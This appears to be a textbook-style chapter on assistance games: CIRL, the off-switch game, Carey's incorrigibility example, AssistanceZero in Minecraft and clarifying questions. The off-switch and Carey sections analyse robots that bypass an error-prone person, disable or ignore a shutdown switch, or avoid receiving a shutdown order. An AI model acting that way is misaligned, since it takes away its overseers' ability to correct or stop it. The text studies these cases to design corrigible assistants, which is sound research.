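If the robot will learn nothing more about what the person wants, the expected reward of any plan is its average reward over the possible objectives, which equals its reward under the average objective. The robot therefore loses nothing by replacing the distribution with its mean. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a robot that first watches a person and then works alone. The certainty-equivalent and cautious policies are the same here, as they were for the loss (u − θ)², so only the value of future learning can make the Bayes-optimal policy differ from them. The estimate has to be the mean reward rather than the most likely objective, because a less likely objective can involve a much larger loss.

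*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares the two approaches. Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward learner has two separate modules. The first infers what the person wants and outputs an estimate, which may be a whole distribution. The second maximizes the expected reward under that distribution. Since only the distribution's mean affects this maximization, reward learning is a form of estimating first.

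Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be contacted. The three possible pies all need the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A reward learner cannot form this plan, because it includes an action that depends on an answer the robot does not yet have.

Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 4, and the robot's best guess is right half the time. Alice will be home in an hour, and the crust and the filling each take an hour. Each hour she waits for the pie beyond the minimum lowers the value by 2.

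| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess now and bake | 7 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start baking | 8 |
| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 10 |

If there were only apples in the house, asking her which pie she wanted could not change what the robot baked, so a robot that gave any weight to not bothering her would not ask. Shah and colleagues argued that an assistant of this kind asks only when the answer matters. A reward learner can still ask good questions, but the module that chooses them has no information about which decisions will depend on the answers. The two approaches are equivalent if all communication has to take place before the robot acts.

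### A game with two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, but only the person knows θ. Each sees what the other does. If the two could agree on their policies before the person learned θ, finding the best pair of policies would reduce to a problem with a single decision-maker. The robot would then need to remember only the state of the world and its belief about θ.

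The person's actions then also have a dual effect, because they change what the robot knows. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Without evidence, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. If she makes two of the kind she prefers, the robot makes 90 more of it, worth 67.5 on average.

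She can do better when she is almost indifferent. At θ = 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02, but it leads the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth 1.00, and a robot that understands the signal then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. This raises the average total only from 69.0 to 69.3, because θ falls in that range in only a tenth of cases.

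Teaching had a clearer benefit in their simulated navigation task. Over 500 randomly drawn objectives, a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to be informative than from ones that earned the most reward. In a cooking task, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the person sometimes waited because picking up an ingredient would probably have misled the robot. Waiting would have been a mistake if she had been cooking alone.

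Even a perfectly rational person's ordinary behaviour can leave a robot unsure what she wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. For tea, she has to fill the kettle first. For coffee, filling the kettle and grinding the beans are equally good first steps, so she fills the kettle half the time. When the robot sees her fill it, the probability that she wants tea rises only to 2/3. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is such a limit for two goals when every best action for one is also a best action for the other. Its remedy is one round of teaching and interpretation. If she wants coffee, she grinds the beans first to make that clear, and the robot, expecting this, infers that she wants tea if she fills the kettle.

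### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action, and the person knows its value to her, U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive.

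Let the robot's belief about U be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Acting is worth μ, while letting her decide is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This table compares letting her decide with the better of the robot's other two options.

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Best value without her | Value if she decides | Gain |
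|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.000002 | 0.000002 |

Her decision reveals only whether U is positive, but the robot's best choice depends only on that, so the gain equals the value of perfect information about U. It is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. If consulting her lowered the payoff by 0.01, the robot would still consult her at μ = σ = 1, but at μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 it would act without her.

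The gain also depends on the connection between her choice and U. If the robot models her as a random event, like a lightning strike that is just as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, it has no reason to defer to her.

### People who make mistakes

A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to show that deferring is right only if the person's judgement is good enough. They let her allow the action with probability

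1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

so she errs mostly when little is at stake. A larger β means more errors. The robot's gain from deferring is then

σ² × E[slope of this curve at U] − |μ| × Pr(she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is the benefit from her interventions being related to U, and the second is what the robot would lose if they were random. With μ = σ = β = 1, the gain is 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so the robot would do better to bypass her.

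In this model, the gain is positive exactly when β is below σ²/(2|μ|). At μ = σ = 1 the limit is 0.5, which corresponds to a person who wrongly stops an action worth 0.5 about 27 percent of the time. If the robot is more confident, with σ = 0.5 and μ still 1, the limit falls to 0.125, and the robot bypasses anyone who would wrongly stop such an action more than 1.8 percent of the time.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when the person first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from that message. If she is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

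Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful on average when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

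People may also not yet know what they want. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may be finding out whether she likes it, but a robot that assumes she already knows will conclude that she likes it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a robot that helps a person choose among options whose rewards she is still learning.

### When the true objective is missing

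A person's feedback cannot help a robot if every objective it considers possible is wrong. Carey (2017) gives an example with a single programming error in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

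The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no recommendation from the person can change its choice, and her information has no value to it. In the 5 percent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, which the other cases cannot offset because none yields more than 2. An off switch does not help, because the faulty robot's estimates give it no reason to obey.

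The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct. A wider prior would help. Suppose the faulty robot gave the correct sign a probability of 1 percent and expected the person to recommend the worse action 0.5 percent of the time. If she recommended the safe action, the probability that the risky one was worth −50 would rise to about 50 percent, and the robot would follow her advice.

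Carey replies that designers cannot foresee every error, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and objectives is intractable. He considers a robot programmed to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes. The person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores her, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This fails if the robot can find a way to act without ever receiving the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can also fail. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, and a reward that only offsets the robot's loss from shutting down is not enough if avoiding the button brings a slight benefit.

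### Building houses with an unknown plan

Early assistance games usually had about ten possible objectives or fewer, because larger games took too much computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person sees the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

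Laidlaw and colleagues first used a fixed model of how people build, which turned the game into a planning problem with a hidden goal. They then trained an assistant with PPO, the standard learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, probably because starting to build without knowing the plan mostly loses points, and because the person's actions add noise to the shared reward.

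Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict the plan, the person's next action, the assistant's best action and the future reward. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations, and the network learns from the search and from what actually happened. In tests with new houses, Laidlaw and colleagues gave the simulated person a fixed amount of time.

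| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

The model of the person matters too. Real people built 25 percent of a house in three minutes. Models trained only to earn points built about 80 percent in that time, and models that only imitated people were too slow. The best model combined imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions with five people, and built 26 percent.

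With that model of the person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what the person would do next and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other also learned from recordings of an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of training most chatbots. The imitation-trained assistants reduced the person's actions from 245 to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the expert-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after someone removed one.

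These comparisons do not isolate the value of planning for future learning, because none of the other assistants used AssistanceZero's predictions of the plan while treating them as certain. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual later stage of chatbot training, because it would have required comparing single steps in the game. It is hard to say, for example, whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

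### Repeated games and conversations

An assistant may also have to learn how a person's actions relate to her preferences. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study this in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). In each round, the person has a preference the assistant cannot see. The assistant observes her action, responds, and sees the resulting reward, but not what another response would have earned. The paper measures the shortfall in reward from the best pair of policies in hindsight, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such repeated games.

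Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as actions and a hidden task as the objective. This would give chatbots a reason to ask clarifying questions, which training on single responses discourages. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to assistants based on language models. Its system, REVOIR, decides when to ask by estimating how useful the answer would be. For realism, the test uses a simulated user that differs from the assistant's model of the user.

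Such an estimate requires the assistant to know how uncertain it is. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task where language models place pieces with a human partner's help. The models asked questions more often when they reported more uncertainty, but the reports barely distinguished right placements from wrong ones. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would catch 57 to 68 percent of a model's wrong placements, but also 41 to 48 percent of its correct ones.
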